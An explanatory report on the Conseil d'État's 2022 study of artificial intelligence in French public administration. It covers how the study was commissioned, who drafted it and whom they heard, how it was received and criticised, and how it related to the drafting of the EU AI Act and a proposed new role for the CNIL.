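# The Origins and Drafting of the Conseil d'État's 2022 Study on Artificial Intelligence in Public Action

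## What is the Conseil d'État, and what did the Prime Minister ask it to study?

The Conseil d'État's *Intelligence artificielle et action publique* (2022) is a policy study of artificial intelligence in French public administration. Jean Castex, then Prime Minister, requested it in 2021, and the Conseil d'État published it on 30 August 2022. Its subtitle means "building trust, serving performance". In the study, the Conseil d'État argues that public bodies should use AI far more than they do, on conditions that citizens and public employees can accept.

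The Conseil d'État (literally the Council of State) has no close counterpart in the English-speaking world, because it both judges the French administration and advises it. As a court, it has the last word in disputes between public authorities and the people or companies who challenge them. As a legal adviser, it examines the government's bills and draft decrees before the government adopts them, along with some bills from members of Parliament. It also writes studies, which the Conseil d'État's *2022 Activity Report* describes as a "forward-looking role in improving public policy". Studies are a small part of the workload: for 2025 the Conseil d'État counted 10,693 cases judged, 869 opinions and five studies. (Bruno Lasserre, a former head of the institution, told an inquiry of the Assemblée nationale, the lower house of Parliament, that it had four functions. The fourth is presumably the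 management of the administrative courts, which has its own part in the annual public report.)

When the Conseil d'État gives an opinion, it checks that a draft text is lawful, coherent and workable, and leaves the political choices to the government. In 2022 it examined 1,079 draft texts, 99% of them in under two months (Conseil d'État, 2023). A study covers a subject rather than a draft text, takes many months, and can recommend policy. Once a year the Conseil d'État publishes a large study on a theme it chooses, which in 2022 was social networks. The AI study belongs to a separate collection, and the Prime Minister set its subject and questions.

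Such a study binds nobody, not even the Prime Minister. Its proposals gain legal force only if the government or Parliament writes them into a legal text. In 2010, for example, the Prime Minister asked for a study when the government was preparing to transpose an EU directive on mediation in cross-border disputes and wanted to extend the same rules to purely domestic ones. The ordinance of November 2011 drew on that study to give French law its first definition of mediation, according to the Conseil d'État. Adoption can also be slow and partial. A 2016 study on whistleblowers supplied ideas for a law of the same year, but Parliament followed its recommendations more closely only in March 2022, according to the Conseil d'État's activity report for 2021.

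The AI study is presented as "a proposal", a set of reference points for a strategy that others would have to decide. On some legal questions it makes no proposal. For example, the study predicts that case law will gradually define the rules governing an administration's decision to use an AI system. The Conseil d'État will write much of that case law itself, and its rulings, unlike the study, are binding.

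### The vocabulary

Scientists, politicians and administrators have no agreed definition of artificial intelligence, so the Conseil d'État began by defining its terms. Its unit of analysis is the *AI system* (*système d'IA*, or SIA), meaning a whole product or service that uses one or more pieces of software built with AI techniques. A car's parking aid, for example, depends on software, but that software is part of a physical product and serves the product's function. The Conseil d'État therefore preferred not to equate the system with its software.

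In *rule-based AI*, also called symbolic AI, people write the rules. The program stores them in a knowledge base, and a component called an inference engine applies those that fit the facts of a case. For example, a benefits calculator can use a rule that an allowance is due if the applicant is over a certain age, has more than a certain number of children and earns less than a certain sum.

In *machine learning*, engineers supply examples, such as millions of photographs of cats, instead of writing those rules. The machine builds a model from the regularities it finds in the examples, and the model can then identify a cat in a new photograph.

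The same task can often be done with hand-written rules or with machine learning. In a fictitious example from the Conseil d'État, a tool helps check whether an appeal to an administrative court is admissible. A programmer could transcribe the relevant articles of the code and the case law, or a model could infer from a very large number of past judgments that the time limit is usually two months, with exceptions in certain fields. The choice matters to people affected by a decision. With the first method, an official can point to the rule that produced a refusal, while with some forms of machine learning even the designers may struggle to reconstruct how the system reached its result.

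### The mission letter

Castex set out the request in a mission letter to the vice-president, who despite the title heads the Conseil d'État. The study reproduces the letter as annex 1. Castex used "artificial intelligence" narrowly, to mean techniques based on "so-called self-learning" programs, that is, machine learning. The Conseil d'État adopted a wider definition that includes rule-based systems, as the draft EU regulation did. Castex wrote that self-learning programs had become a massive phenomenon within a few years, and that the public sector could not stay out of it, however legitimate the worries.

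He gave the state two roles. It uses these technologies and stands to benefit from them, but it must also guarantee, at home and through its international action, that their development does not upset ethical or democratic balances. These roles can conflict, since an administration that wants quicker decisions must also answer for how it makes them.

Castex mentioned a general fear of losing control over computer tools, and added a concern specific to government, respect for the principles of public service when officials decide individual cases. He wanted the study to guard against three risks: the state might lose sovereignty, public bodies might use personal data in ways that violate privacy, and they might examine people's situations with too little attention to their particular circumstances. He contrasted these risks with the expected gains in efficiency and in the quality of decisions.

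The Prime Minister asked for the work in three stages. The Conseil d'État was first to clarify the concepts, then use them to map the tools already in use across the state and other public bodies. The map was to include both tools that already counted as AI and those to which administrations might soon apply it. This was a larger job than the letter suggests, because nobody had kept an inventory of AI in the French public sector. The Conseil d'État had to build one, which it called illustrative.

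Castex next asked for an assessment of how AI might affect the quality of public action, in light of developments in EU law. He listed health, justice, education, employment, internal security, and the services with investigative powers (tax, competition and customs). He added that internal security was so complex and sensitive that it would probably need further studies of its own. Much of his list concerns inspection and enforcement, and the Conseil d'État later warned that surveillance and control systems could come to shape how citizens see public AI as a whole. It recommended investing just as much in systems that provide a service, and pointed out that the techniques used to find benefit fraud can also find people who never claimed a benefit they were owed.

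For the last stage, Castex asked the Conseil d'État to define the conditions for good use of AI, given the risks, and to determine whether its spread called for particular legal guarantees. The Conseil d'État answered that a framework law might be too rigid and soon out of date, and recommended official guidelines instead.

Castex wanted the study before the end of 2021, a deadline the Conseil d'État missed by three months. The date of his letter is less certain, because the copy in annex 1 is undated. The French press release, the Conseil d'État's *S'engager dans l'intelligence artificielle pour un meilleur service public* (2022), mentions the Prime Minister's request but no month. The trade publication ActuIA placed the request in June 2021, in an article about the study's release more than a year later. That date would explain the letter's reference to developments in EU law, since the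 European Commission had proposed its AI regulation in April 2021, and a year-end deadline makes sense for a letter sent around the middle of the year. June 2021 is therefore the most likely date, though it rests on a single secondary source and the exact day is unknown.

### The policy behind the request

By 2021 the French government had been commissioning work on AI for more than four years. The first project, France IA, ran from January to March 2017, with 17 working groups and about fifty proposals. That September, Prime Minister Édouard Philippe gave the mathematician and member of Parliament Cédric Villani a six-month mission on a national and European strategy. This led to *Donner un sens à l'intelligence artificielle* (Villani, Schoenauer and colleagues, 2018), usually known as the Villani report. It recommended concentrating on health, the environment, transport and defence, opening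 up more data, and keeping researchers in France through better pay and less paperwork. It also recommended that the state be a "powerful engine" of the transformation, with AI built into the conduct of public policy and a coordinator working across ministries.

The national AI strategy followed in 2018, but most of its money went to purposes other than the administration's own use of AI. The Observatoire IA Panthéon-Sorbonne's *Chronologie des principales actions des autorités publiques françaises sur l'intelligence artificielle* (2022) puts the initial budget at nearly €1.5 billion for 2018 to 2022. It funded interdisciplinary institutes, research chairs, doctoral programmes and computing power for public research, including the Jean Zay supercomputer. The Cour des comptes (2025), France's national audit office, later concluded that this first phase essentially sought to strengthen research.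 On 8 November 2021, while the Conseil d'État was working on its study, the government launched a second phase to train more people and spread AI through the economy. Neither phase focused mainly on the administration's own use of AI, and Castex's request addressed that gap.

In the study's introduction, the Conseil d'État contrasted the large amount of writing on AI in general with the "modest number" of reports and articles on its deployment in public action. It presented the study as a contribution to a public-sector strategy that, after the 2018 strategy, still largely had to be built. The pre-2022 literature does seem thin on deployment inside administrations, where even a basic inventory was missing. This is less true of algorithms and their dangers. The CNIL, the data protection authority, had already run a public debate on the ethics of algorithms and AI, and in December 2017 it recommended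 a national platform for auditing algorithms. The literature has also grown since the study. In a report for three state inspectorates, Letier, Mercier and colleagues (2026) estimate that up to 40% of public employees may be using AI tools on their own initiative, outside any rules. Neither Castex's letter nor the study's introduction mentions this problem.

### The finished document

The main text runs to a little over 200 pages in four parts. The first defines AI and tries to dispel science-fiction ideas about it. The second surveys existing uses and argues for faster deployment. The third sets out principles for trustworthy public AI, guidelines for applying them, and the remedies people have in court. These three parts follow the letter fairly closely. The fourth, on staff, data, computing resources and governance, covers matters that Castex had not spelled out, including whether an administration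 should build a system or buy one.

The study deliberately discusses opportunities before risks, and describes this as a departure from a habit in the literature, especially among lawyers. It focuses on public bodies as designers and users of AI systems, with the regulation of private AI in the background.

Ten annexes follow:

1. the mission letter
2. the members of the working group
3. the people it heard
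4. a glossary
5. key dates in the history of AI
6. a summary of the draft EU regulation
7. the method and results of a questionnaire to administrations
8. the organisations involved in public-sector AI
9. the map of use cases, which alone takes up some 80 pages
10. a note on the existing French legal framework

The third part of the study is built around seven principles. The Conseil d'État's English announcement, *Turning to artificial intelligence for better public service*, translates the second as "efficiency" and the last as "strategic independence"; the names below stay closer to the French. The study warns that the principles will have to be reconciled with one another. For instance, more computing power may improve a system's results but also enlarge its environmental footprint.

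- **Human primacy:** systems serve the general interest, and people supervise them and answer for their errors.
- **Performance:** each administration sets an acceptable level of accuracy, robustness and speed, and automation must not make the service worse.
- **Equity and non-discrimination:** designers state which idea of fairness they have chosen and check for bias, above all in training data.
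- **Transparency:** people learn when an administration uses AI on their case and can get an explanation in plain language, while the competent authorities can audit the system.
- **Safety:** in the sense of cybersecurity, including attacks that poison training data or trick a model.
- **Environmental sustainability:** designers weigh extra performance against its ecological cost.
- **Strategic autonomy:** France reduces and chooses its technological dependencies, without aiming at self-sufficiency.

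## Who wrote the study, whom did they hear, and how did it reach the public?

The Conseil d'État assigned the study to a ten-seat group and filled six seats with its own members. Thierry Tuot, deputy president of the interior section, one of the sections that advise on draft laws and decrees, chaired the group. The two rapporteurs, who draft the text in such groups, were Alexandre Lallet, a senior member in the tenth chamber of the litigation section, and Thalia Breton, a more junior member in the fourth. Laurent Cytermann also came from the judicial side, while Jean Lessi and Timothée Paris worked in advisory sections. In annex 2, the Conseil d'État lists these six members' posts but no earlier work on computing, so it documents only their legal experience.

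The outsiders were closer to the technology. Nadi Bou Hanna, head of the state's digital directorate DINUM, sent two people from its data department, Etalab: Paul-Antoine Chevalier, who ran its AI laboratory, and Périca Sucevic, who led its law and society unit. Thierry Lambert, the government's delegate for public transformation, sent three of his staff, including Cécile le Guen, who managed data-based management tools. Renaud Vedel was the national coordinator for AI, a post of the kind the Villani report had recommended. The tenth member was Antoine Louvaris, a professor of public law who co-directed a master's degree in business law. Of these people, Chevalier most clearly had practical experience of AI inside the administration.

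Four interns also helped, two of them with the drafting. No one in the group came from a company, union, association or local authority. People from such organizations could address the group only in the hearings.

### The hearings

Annex 3 has 120 entries, many of them for a lead speaker who brought colleagues. Sorted by the speaker's main role, they divide like this:

| Kind | Entries | Examples |
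|---|---|---|
| Ministries, state agencies, social security bodies, courts | 49 | Cédric O, the minister for digital affairs; the tax and customs administrations; the employment service |
| Researchers, universities, hospitals | 26 | Francis Bach of Inria, the national computing research institute |
| Companies, consultancies, trade bodies, a law firm | 11 | Google, Dataiku, Capgemini, Accenture |
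| Unions | 6 | CFDT, Force ouvrière, UNSA, Solidaires |
| Local authorities | 5 | Paris, Lille, Nantes, Rouen, Le Havre |
| Advisory and standards bodies, one member of Parliament | 4 | The national digital council; Cédric Villani |
| Rights bodies | 3 | CNIL; the Défenseur des droits (the rights ombudsman); CNCDH (the human rights commission) |
| Non-governmental organisations | 1 | AlgorithmWatch |
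| European Commission and the border agency Frontex | 10 | Advisers to three commissioners |
| European Parliament | 3 | Axel Voss, Dragoș Tudorache |
| Council of Europe | 2 | Officials of its commission on the efficiency of justice |

These numbers refer to entries on the list, not meetings. For example, one institute for heart and metabolic disease has four entries, and the family benefits fund has two.

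The Conseil d'État heard mostly from the state itself. Eleven of the 49 state entries are for officials who oversaw the data and algorithms of their own ministry or agency, and the Conseil d'État also heard its own deputy secretary general for the administrative courts. State officials are well placed to inform a study of how administrations use AI, since they know what they run and what has failed. They are weaker sources on what the public will accept, and the study treats public acceptance as a condition of success.

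Security was well represented among those the group heard, although Castex had expected it to need separate studies. The group heard Laurent Nunez, then coordinator of intelligence and counter-terrorism; Tracfin, the financial intelligence unit; Viginum, which looks for foreign disinformation; and the cybersecurity agency. Michel Cadot, the government's delegate for the 2024 Olympic Games, came with his security adviser.

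Many of the companies had something to sell to the administrations under study. Google's four representatives included its public-sector sales manager for France, Italy, Spain and Portugal and its manager for local authorities. Dataiku, Capgemini and Sopra Steria also sent people from their public-sector businesses. Their evidence is more useful for learning what the market offers than for deciding whether an administration should build a system or buy one.

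Vedel, Sucevic and Chevalier appear in both annexes because they belonged to the group and also gave evidence to it. The Conseil d'État proposed that the government consider strengthening, or even repositioning, Etalab and the national coordinator. Officials of both offices therefore took part in preparing a proposal from which their offices could gain. There is no sign that they steered it, and the annexes make their double role easy to find, but their hearings can't count as independent support for the proposal.

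The six union entries are all for organisations that represent public employees. The CGT, one of the largest French confederations, isn't among them.

AlgorithmWatch, a Berlin-based group that monitors automated decision-making, is the only campaigning organisation on the list. La Quadrature du Net, a French digital rights association, is not on it, although it was working on the subject at the time. Its *S'opposer à la vidéosurveillance automatisée* (2022), a response to a CNIL consultation, describes three years of documenting and fighting cameras that automatically detect behaviour of interest to the police. The response is dated 11 March, less than three weeks before the study was adopted.

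The association's absence from the annex doesn't prove that the group refused to hear it, because the annex lists only people who spoke and the association may have declined an invitation. It is fair to infer only that no French campaigning association spoke to the group, so objections to police uses of AI had to come from AlgorithmWatch, the unions or public bodies with a rights mandate.

A hearing did not guarantee influence either. Three people from the CNCDH, the official advisory commission on human rights, met the group. But the Conseil d'État opposed an outright ban on remote biometric identification in public places, which the CNCDH (2022) unanimously recommended a week after the study's adoption.

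### From adoption to publication

Castex commissioned the study on 24 June 2021, according to *Conseil d'Etat releases report on the deployment of AI systems in the public sector*, an article on a specialist site about AI law. The copy of his letter omits the day, but ActuIA also gives the month as June. He set a deadline of the end of the year, about six months away, but the work took nine months.

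The General Assembly, the Conseil d'État's highest advisory formation, adopted the study in plenary session on 31 March 2022. The vice-president normally chairs the assembly, and all the senior members can sit in plenary session. The rapporteurs present their draft, and the members debate it, may amend it, and vote. Adoption makes a working group's draft the position of the institution, so the title page has no author's name. It gives the date of the session but not the result of the vote.

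Élisabeth Borne replaced Castex as Prime Minister in May 2022. The Conseil d'État published the study on 30 August, five months after adoption, and did not explain the interval in its press release. In a later document, it said it had given the study to the Prime Minister in August 2022. If that date is correct, the study went to Borne's government rather than the one that had requested it.

The authors do not seem to have updated the text during those five months. The published introduction still describes the European Commission's draft AI regulation as "less than a year" old, which was true in March but no longer true by the end of August.

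### How the Conseil d'État presented it

The Conseil d'État opens its press release by describing fears about AI as "often exaggerated", and gives examples that it considers largely so: the enslavement of people by machines, the manipulation of behaviour, and mass surveillance. The list places enslavement by machines, which belongs to science fiction, alongside mass surveillance, which is the subject of a live dispute about cameras in French cities.

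The release then describes the benefits of AI. Services could run around the clock, and administrations could handle requests faster and treat people more equally. Officials would have more time for the public if software sent acknowledgements and asked for missing documents. The rest of the release covers the seven principles, training and recruitment, easier data sharing between administrations, and a new role for the CNIL. It mentions defence and security only as fields that already use AI. It leaves out the study's chapter on the remedies people have in court and the warning that AI is sometimes the wrong answer to a problem.

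### Reception

The first responses were friendly or neutral. ActuIA summarised the text without criticism. The specialist article that dates Castex's request called the study "a very positive contribution" to the debate. *Report of the State Council on AI* (2022), from the Sorbonne's AI centre, SCAI, simply reproduces the opening of the press release in English. SCAI's director had spoken to the group.

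CNFPT, the body that trains local government staff, later used an extract from the study in an examination paper. The extract covers the seven principles and appears alongside the state's digital roadmap of March 2024.

The Assemblée nationale's *Utilisation de l'intelligence artificielle par l'État* records a question that Philippe Latombe, a centrist deputy, put to the government in April 2023. Latombe called the study excellent but raised a newer concern, ChatGPT, which he noted had already written an amendment that deputies had debated. He asked for the government's roadmap. Stanislas Guerini, the minister for the civil service, promised experiments within weeks, French or European tools, and support for staff, but did not mention the study.

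### Was it too enthusiastic about security?

Criticism that names the study is scarce. The clearest example is *rapport Conseil d'Etat sur l'intelligence artificielle*, a thread that the user raphhart opened soon after publication on the forum of Technopolice, La Quadrature du Net's campaign against police technology. Participants copied out the passages that bothered them. In one, the Conseil d'État argues that security and control uses should be encouraged, provided they come with very solid safeguards. In another, it accepts that real-time biometric recognition in public places needs very strict rules but doubts that prohibition should be the norm, citing its use to find an abducted child or spot a known terrorist in a crowd.

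A forum thread is weak evidence, but published work that doesn't discuss the study makes the same objections in more detail. La Quadrature du Net's *Projet de loi relatif aux Jeux Olympiques et Paralympiques de 2024* (2023) is a dossier against a clause that would allow police to test algorithmic video surveillance. This software analyses camera footage and alerts an operator when it detects a chosen event, such as a person lying on the ground or standing still.

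La Quadrature du Net argued that no public scientific evidence showed the software to be effective. It also expected the trial to become permanent, as had happened with emergency powers and with the intelligence services' automated "black boxes". Training the software requires huge numbers of images of people, which conflicts with the data protection rule that an organisation should collect as little data as possible. The association concluded that only a ban would be sufficient.

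The researcher Félix Tréguer (2022) makes the wider case against relying on safeguards in *Face à l'automatisation des bureaucraties d'État, l'accommodement ou le refus ?*. He compared today's remedies (transparency, explanations, audits, ethical charters) with the rules that states adopted in the 1960s and 1970s, when they first brought in computers. He found the two strikingly similar and judged that forty years of experience had shown them to be too weak. The Conseil d'État, by contrast, considers that the 1978 data protection law made France a model of good practice and that the country should continue on that path.

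The Conseil d'État expects administrations to weigh each use of AI against people's rights, case by case, subject to review by the courts. Guglielmi (2023), a law professor, doubted how far that review goes in *Contrôle des algorithmes et droit du contentieux administratif français*. In his view, the health crisis of 2020 had shown that the administrative judge serves government policy first when decisions restrict freedoms the most. If he is right, the main safeguard would be weakest when people most need it, but he draws on one exceptional period and doesn't test his view against a body of judgments.

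The Conseil d'État broke with the legal habit of starting from the risks and ordered the chapters to encourage administrations to adopt these tools. Critics complain that the safeguards won't hold, and putting the risks first would not answer them.

The criticism seems fair as a judgement on tone. A public commission that the group had heard wanted to ban one of the main instruments of mass surveillance, so the fear of such surveillance was not idle. The group did recognise the problem, since it advised against deploying repressive systems before the public and staff were ready to accept them. But it wanted investment in service uses partly to avoid slowing the repressive ones too much. La Quadrature du Net sees public resistance as a reason to stop, but on the group's reasoning it is an obstacle to manage.

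### What the closing date fixed

The authors finished the study in March 2022. They declined to make assumptions about what AI systems would become able to do, because progress was so fast that their analysis risked being obsolete at once. They would not ask whether self-driving vehicles would one day use French roads, or whether an AI system could produce a solid study of AI in the public sector in the twenty-first century. They were more willing to generalise about adoption, which they thought was always slower than people imagine.

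The study described general AI, meaning a system able to do all the tasks that people usually do, as "today" a matter of science fiction, and the mass replacement of public employees as purely theoretical. The Conseil d'État knew about language models, since a footnote mentions Codex, an OpenAI tool that writes computer code from instructions in ordinary language.

ChatGPT came out in November 2022 (Acteurs publics, 2024), three months after the study was published and almost eight months after it was adopted. Within months, ChatGPT had written the amendment that Latombe mentioned. In April 2026, Letier and colleagues called AI a major lever for changing public action, though not an automatic one, and still described French administrations' adoption of it as recent.

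The refusal to forecast has therefore held up better than the label "science fiction". Although most of the century remains, an administration could already commission and evaluate an AI-written study of AI in the public sector.

### The courts' own charter

In December 2025 the Conseil d'État set out an AI charter for the administrative courts, including itself. The charter covers everyone who works in them, from judges to interns, and mainly concerns generative AI. The Conseil d'État lists the study's seven principles among the charter's bases, along with the ethical charter of the Council of Europe's commission on the efficiency of justice. Two officials from that commission had spoken to the study's working group.

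The charter also has seven principles, but the list is different. It splits human primacy into two principles, that only people decide and that people always check. It drops performance as a principle and requires it only of tools that the courts build themselves. That change makes sense for a court, where a quick answer is worth little unless the judge has reached it independently.

Under the charter, staff may not use AI to interpret a rule, establish facts or propose the outcome of a case. They also may not put case files, draft judgments or draft decrees into an outside system. But the Conseil d'État chose not to block online chatbots on work computers, and trusts its staff to verify what they take from them. The courts' own AI projects are modest, such as removing names from published judgments and improving legal searches. As a warning to staff not to overrate AI, the charter reprints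 a passage from the 2022 study on how poorly AI systems still compare with the full range of human abilities.

Transparency is the least settled point. After examining a draft of the charter, the courts' ethics college, the Collège de déontologie de la juridiction administrative, asked in its *Avis n° 2025-5 du 29 octobre 2025* (2025) whether litigants should be told when a court had used AI on their case, be it an in-house or external tool. The final charter commits the courts to disclosing which systems they develop and what they use them for. Its detailed transparency commitments appear in the section on these in-house systems, but the tools staff can already use are mostly external.

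## How did the unfinished EU AI Act shape the text?

When the working group began in the summer of 2021, the AI Act was still a proposal, which the European Commission had presented on 21 April. Slovenia then held the presidency of the Council of the EU, where national governments negotiate legislation, and in December it proposed a compromise text with a narrower definition of AI and new exclusions. France held the presidency from January to June 2022, so it was chairing those negotiations when the General Assembly adopted the study.

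The study uses the Slovenian text as its working version and summarises it in annex 6. The Conseil d'État recommended that French law reuse the EU's concepts and definitions as far as possible, because the field already had too many competing terms. It also expected the regulation to fill most of the gaps in French law. The largest gap concerned systems that use no personal data, which French law hardly regulated even when they had major effects on people's rights. The study also took the GDPR, the EU's General Data Protection Regulation, as given. The AI Act would add to the GDPR's obligations, and a system that complied with the AI Act could still breach the GDPR.

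### What the draft required of public bodies

The draft sorted AI systems by risk:

- **Prohibited:** subliminal manipulation, exploiting people's vulnerabilities, social scoring and, with exceptions, real-time biometric identification by police in public places.
- **High-risk:** systems used, for example, to admit students, grant social benefits or check people at borders. They would need risk management, good-quality data, technical documentation, activity logs, human oversight and protection against attack.
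- **Subject to transparency duties:** chatbots, for instance, whose users must be able to know that they are dealing with a machine.
- **Everything else:** no specific duties, only encouragement to adopt codes of conduct.

The draft Act placed most obligations on the provider, meaning whoever developed a system, or had it developed, and put it into service under its own name. An administration that built a system for its own use was both provider and user, while one that bought a finished product was only a user and had lighter duties, though the Conseil d'État expected suppliers to pass on their compliance costs. Members of the public, such as a student entering choices on Parcoursup, the national university admissions platform, were neither providers nor users. The draft described them as people exposed to a system or interacting with it.

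The Conseil d'État concluded that a large share of public AI would be high-risk, but the study is inconsistent about who would check these systems. The chapter on legal rules mentions certification by an independent body, whereas annex 6 correctly states that, under the draft AI Act, the provider would assess almost all of the administration's high-risk systems. The Conseil d'État wanted administrations to have the option of an outside certificate, which would usually cost more but would reassure the public and help in court.

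The Conseil d'État also examined the draft as the government's legal adviser. Any system within the scope of the regulation, even one with no specific duties, would come under EU law and therefore under the EU Charter of Fundamental Rights. The EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Charter strictly against public authorities, especially those responsible for security. The Conseil d'État advised the government to consider whether the regulation should cover only systems with precise obligations. This narrower scope would have spared the state some litigation, but people dealing with low-risk public systems would have lost a protection.

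### Is a calculator artificial intelligence?

The Commission defined an AI system as software that uses one of a list of techniques and can, for objectives set by people, generate outputs such as content, predictions, recommendations or decisions. The list included machine learning, statistics, and approaches based on logic and knowledge. The Conseil d'État liked that the definition favoured no technique over another, but objected that it covered almost all software. A spreadsheet applies rules to an input and produces a result, much as a word processor does when it suggests a spelling.

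Slovenia tried to narrow the definition of an AI system to one that receives data and inputs from people or machines, infers how to reach objectives set by people, and generates outputs that influence its surroundings. The Conseil d'État pointed out that the input criterion excludes nothing, since even a calculator receives inputs, and that the wording on outputs followed the Commission's logic. Whether the new definition was narrower therefore depended on the meaning of *infer*.

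Machine-learning systems clearly infer, because they build their own method from data. For rule-based systems, the Conseil d'État had to interpret the text. It thought Slovenia probably meant to exclude programs that only carry out simple instructions people fixed in advance, and to include programs with some freedom to choose among rules. It favoured this approach but found the boundary uncertain, and asked for an explanation in the regulation's preamble.

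The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2024/1689* (2024), the final AI Act, dropped the list of techniques. It defines an AI system as a machine-based system that operates with varying levels of autonomy, may adapt after deployment, and infers from its inputs how to generate outputs. The preamble excludes systems that only execute rules written by people, which is close to the clarification the Conseil d'État wanted. The European Parliament had already proposed autonomy as a criterion in October 2020.

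The calculator and two other French systems, Parcoursup and Ariane, show the difference. Ariane is the administrative courts' case-law database, which at the time only found documents containing a keyword. The Conseil d'État discussed all three systems only in relation to the drafts, so the last column applies the later wording to the systems as the Conseil described them.

| System | Commission, April 2021 | Slovenian text, December 2021 | AI Act, 2024 |
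|---|---|---|---|
| Calculator | Covered | Not covered, on the Conseil d'État's reading | Not covered |
| Ariane | Covered, by the same logic | Not covered, on the same reading | Not covered |
| Parcoursup | Covered | Probably covered | Doubtful |

Parcoursup is hard to classify. According to the study, it matches students to courses with the Gale-Shapley algorithm. One side makes offers, the other provisionally keeps the best it has received, and those who are turned down try their next choice until no new offers remain. The Conseil d'État thought Parcoursup seemed to fit the Slovenian definition because it looks for the best solution among many possible pairs. It added that the high stakes of university admissions strengthened the argument for including it.

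Neither argument is very convincing. The algorithm follows fixed steps and has no latitude. The stakes should determine an AI system's risk tier, not whether it is AI. Under the 2024 wording, the matching procedure is therefore probably outside the Act, though this isn't certain. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amends the Act, includes expert systems and AI based on search and optimisation in a list of technologies for the bodies that certify high-risk systems. If Parcoursup is outside the Act, people affected by it must rely on the GDPR and existing French law on algorithmic decisions.

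The Conseil d'État used a wider definition of AI than Castex did, but its map of existing uses concentrates on machine learning and statistical methods, because an inventory based on the Commission's definition would have listed nearly every public information system.

### What the negotiators changed

The biggest change to the Act since the study concerns general-purpose AI. The Slovenian draft already mentioned generative AI in its definition, almost a year before ChatGPT, but it exempted systems with no specific intended purpose. The Conseil d'État considered this exemption fully justified. It gave the example of facial recognition, which can open a staff door or help police identify people in a street, with very different consequences for civil liberties. It therefore thought regulation should begin once someone had chosen a use.

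The final Act also regulates the models themselves. Since August 2025, providers have had to document their models and publish a summary of the training content. Providers of the most powerful models must also assess and reduce systemic risks. The Conseil d'État's example still shows why police uses need stricter rules than door locks. It applies less well to a large language model, because an administration using one cannot inspect the training data or repeat the developer's tests.

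The list of prohibitions has grown as well. The draft had four, while *French Market Surveillance Authorities* (2025), an English version of the government's enforcement plan, lists eight. The additions include building facial recognition databases through untargeted scraping and inferring emotions at work or in schools. They also include predicting that a person will commit a crime, which the Slovenian text had treated as high-risk and so allowed under conditions. The 2026 amendment added AI-generated child sexual abuse material and intimate images made without consent, effective 2 December 2026.

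Between the draft and the final Act, the maximum fine for prohibited practices rose from €30 million or 6% of a company's worldwide turnover to €35 million or 7%. For most other breaches, it fell from €20 million or 4% to €15 million or 3%. Poor training data in a high-risk system, which had the same maximum fine as a prohibited practice in the draft, now falls under the lower maximum. Each member state decides how far these fines apply to its own public bodies.

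### Guidelines before the law

The Conseil d'État estimated that the EU would need two to three years to adopt the regulation and that its obligations might not apply for four or five years. It wanted French public bodies to start earlier. It argued that early safeguards would build trust, and that the government would have to choose a supervisor and identify its high-risk systems anyway. France had adapted its law to the GDPR late and somewhat hastily, and Syntec, a trade body, had put the cost of compliance for French companies at nearly €1 billion a year. A gradual start would also give staff time to learn and reduce the need to hire consultants in an emergency.

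Even so, the Conseil d'État advised against a French framework law. Unless Parliament limited it to public systems, such a law would disadvantage French companies against European competitors. It might also hold back AI unintentionally, commit France to ideas that the EU later abandoned, and weaken the French position in the negotiations. Vague terms would lead to lawsuits. The Conseil d'État did see a need for legislation on particular intrusive techniques, and proposed a general legal regime for software that analyses images from public places and further work on a possible law about regulators' mass collection of online data.

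For everything else, the study proposed guidelines. The digital directorate DINUM would supervise them within the state, and local authorities could use them as a model. The guidelines would borrow the draft regulation's concepts, explain how existing laws fit together, and name any systems the state refused to deploy on ethical or political grounds. They would introduce the EU's requirements in stages, perhaps starting with training data and adding human oversight later. Before choosing AI, an administration would weigh costs against benefits and record its reasoning. Parliament would help make the strategic choices and receive regular reports.

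The guidelines would also set a policy on fully automated decisions, without banning them in principle. The Conseil d'État thought automation suitable for granting a request when this harms no third party or important public interest. It also accepted automation where officials have no discretion and only apply precise rules to objective facts. Administrations were warier. About fifty of them answered the group's survey, and respondents strongly rejected decisions made with no human involved.

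Guidelines are weak because an administration can ignore them. The study describes a 2016 law's softly worded duty to keep control of public information systems as largely wishful thinking, and guidelines would have even less force than that law. The Conseil d'État also accepted that an administration could fall short of a requirement if the expected benefits made up for it and the administration limited the harm. French case law partly addresses the weakness of guidelines, since people can ask the administrative courts to review general documents from public authorities that significantly affect them.

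The forecast of the EU timetable was good at first. The Act entered into force on 1 August 2024, and most of its high-risk rules were due to apply from 2 August 2026, a little over four years after the General Assembly's vote. But on 19 November 2025 the Commission proposed to postpone them (Euronews, 2025). The European Union adopted the delay on 8 July 2026, and it took effect on 27 July, less than a week before the rules would have applied. They will now apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses that concern administrations most, such as benefits, education and policing, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products. Providers and users of older high-risk systems intended for public authorities have until 2 August 2030 to comply.

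The EU said the delay was mainly because technical standards were late, as were the national bodies that would apply the rules. The Conseil d'État had warned that French companies and administrations sent too few people to the meetings where standards are written, and that public bodies might end up following rules designed by the private sector, or even for it.

The delay strengthens the case for interim guidelines, but it is unclear whether the government ever issued any on this model. The closest known successor is the administrative courts' charter, which applies only to those courts. Letier and colleagues' estimate of unofficial AI use among public employees suggests that many staff work outside any broader guidelines that may exist.

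### A new role for the CNIL

The draft required each country to name a national supervisory authority but left the choice largely open, even allowing a government department. The Conseil d'État recommended the CNIL, mainly because so many AI systems process personal data. With a separate authority, an administration would have to discuss the same system with two regulators, which might interpret the rules differently and punish the same conduct twice. A new body would also need its own support services. The draft itself chose the EU institutions' data protection supervisor to supervise their AI.

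The CNIL would have led a network in which regulators of fields such as telecoms, energy and finance helped oversee AI in their own areas.

In its press release, the Conseil d'État called this a "profound transformation" of the CNIL, and it explained in the study why one was necessary. Everyone the group asked about the CNIL's resources found them insufficient. The CNIL had received only 25 extra posts in 2022, whereas the United Kingdom had doubled its regulator's staff when the GDPR came in. The Conseil d'État wanted AI specialists and more people from the innovation sector on the CNIL's board, and enough money to recruit senior staff. Most of the new resources were to go to advice and support rather than authorisations, inspections and penalties. Many administrations had asked for earlier contact with the CNIL, and some complained that its late and rigid interventions had delayed or even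 ended projects.

A body responsible for promoting innovation may protect people less firmly. The Conseil d'État replied that this tension is unavoidable, and that a board with varied members can settle it after a balanced debate. This would make one institution answerable for the compromise, but it would also remove a regulator whose first duty is to defend individuals. The proposed budget would also favour helping administrations over inspecting them. The reply would be stronger if the Conseil d'État had also reserved seats on the board for people affected by public AI. It proposed a separate ethics forum with associations, unions and users, but that forum would not make the CNIL's decisions.

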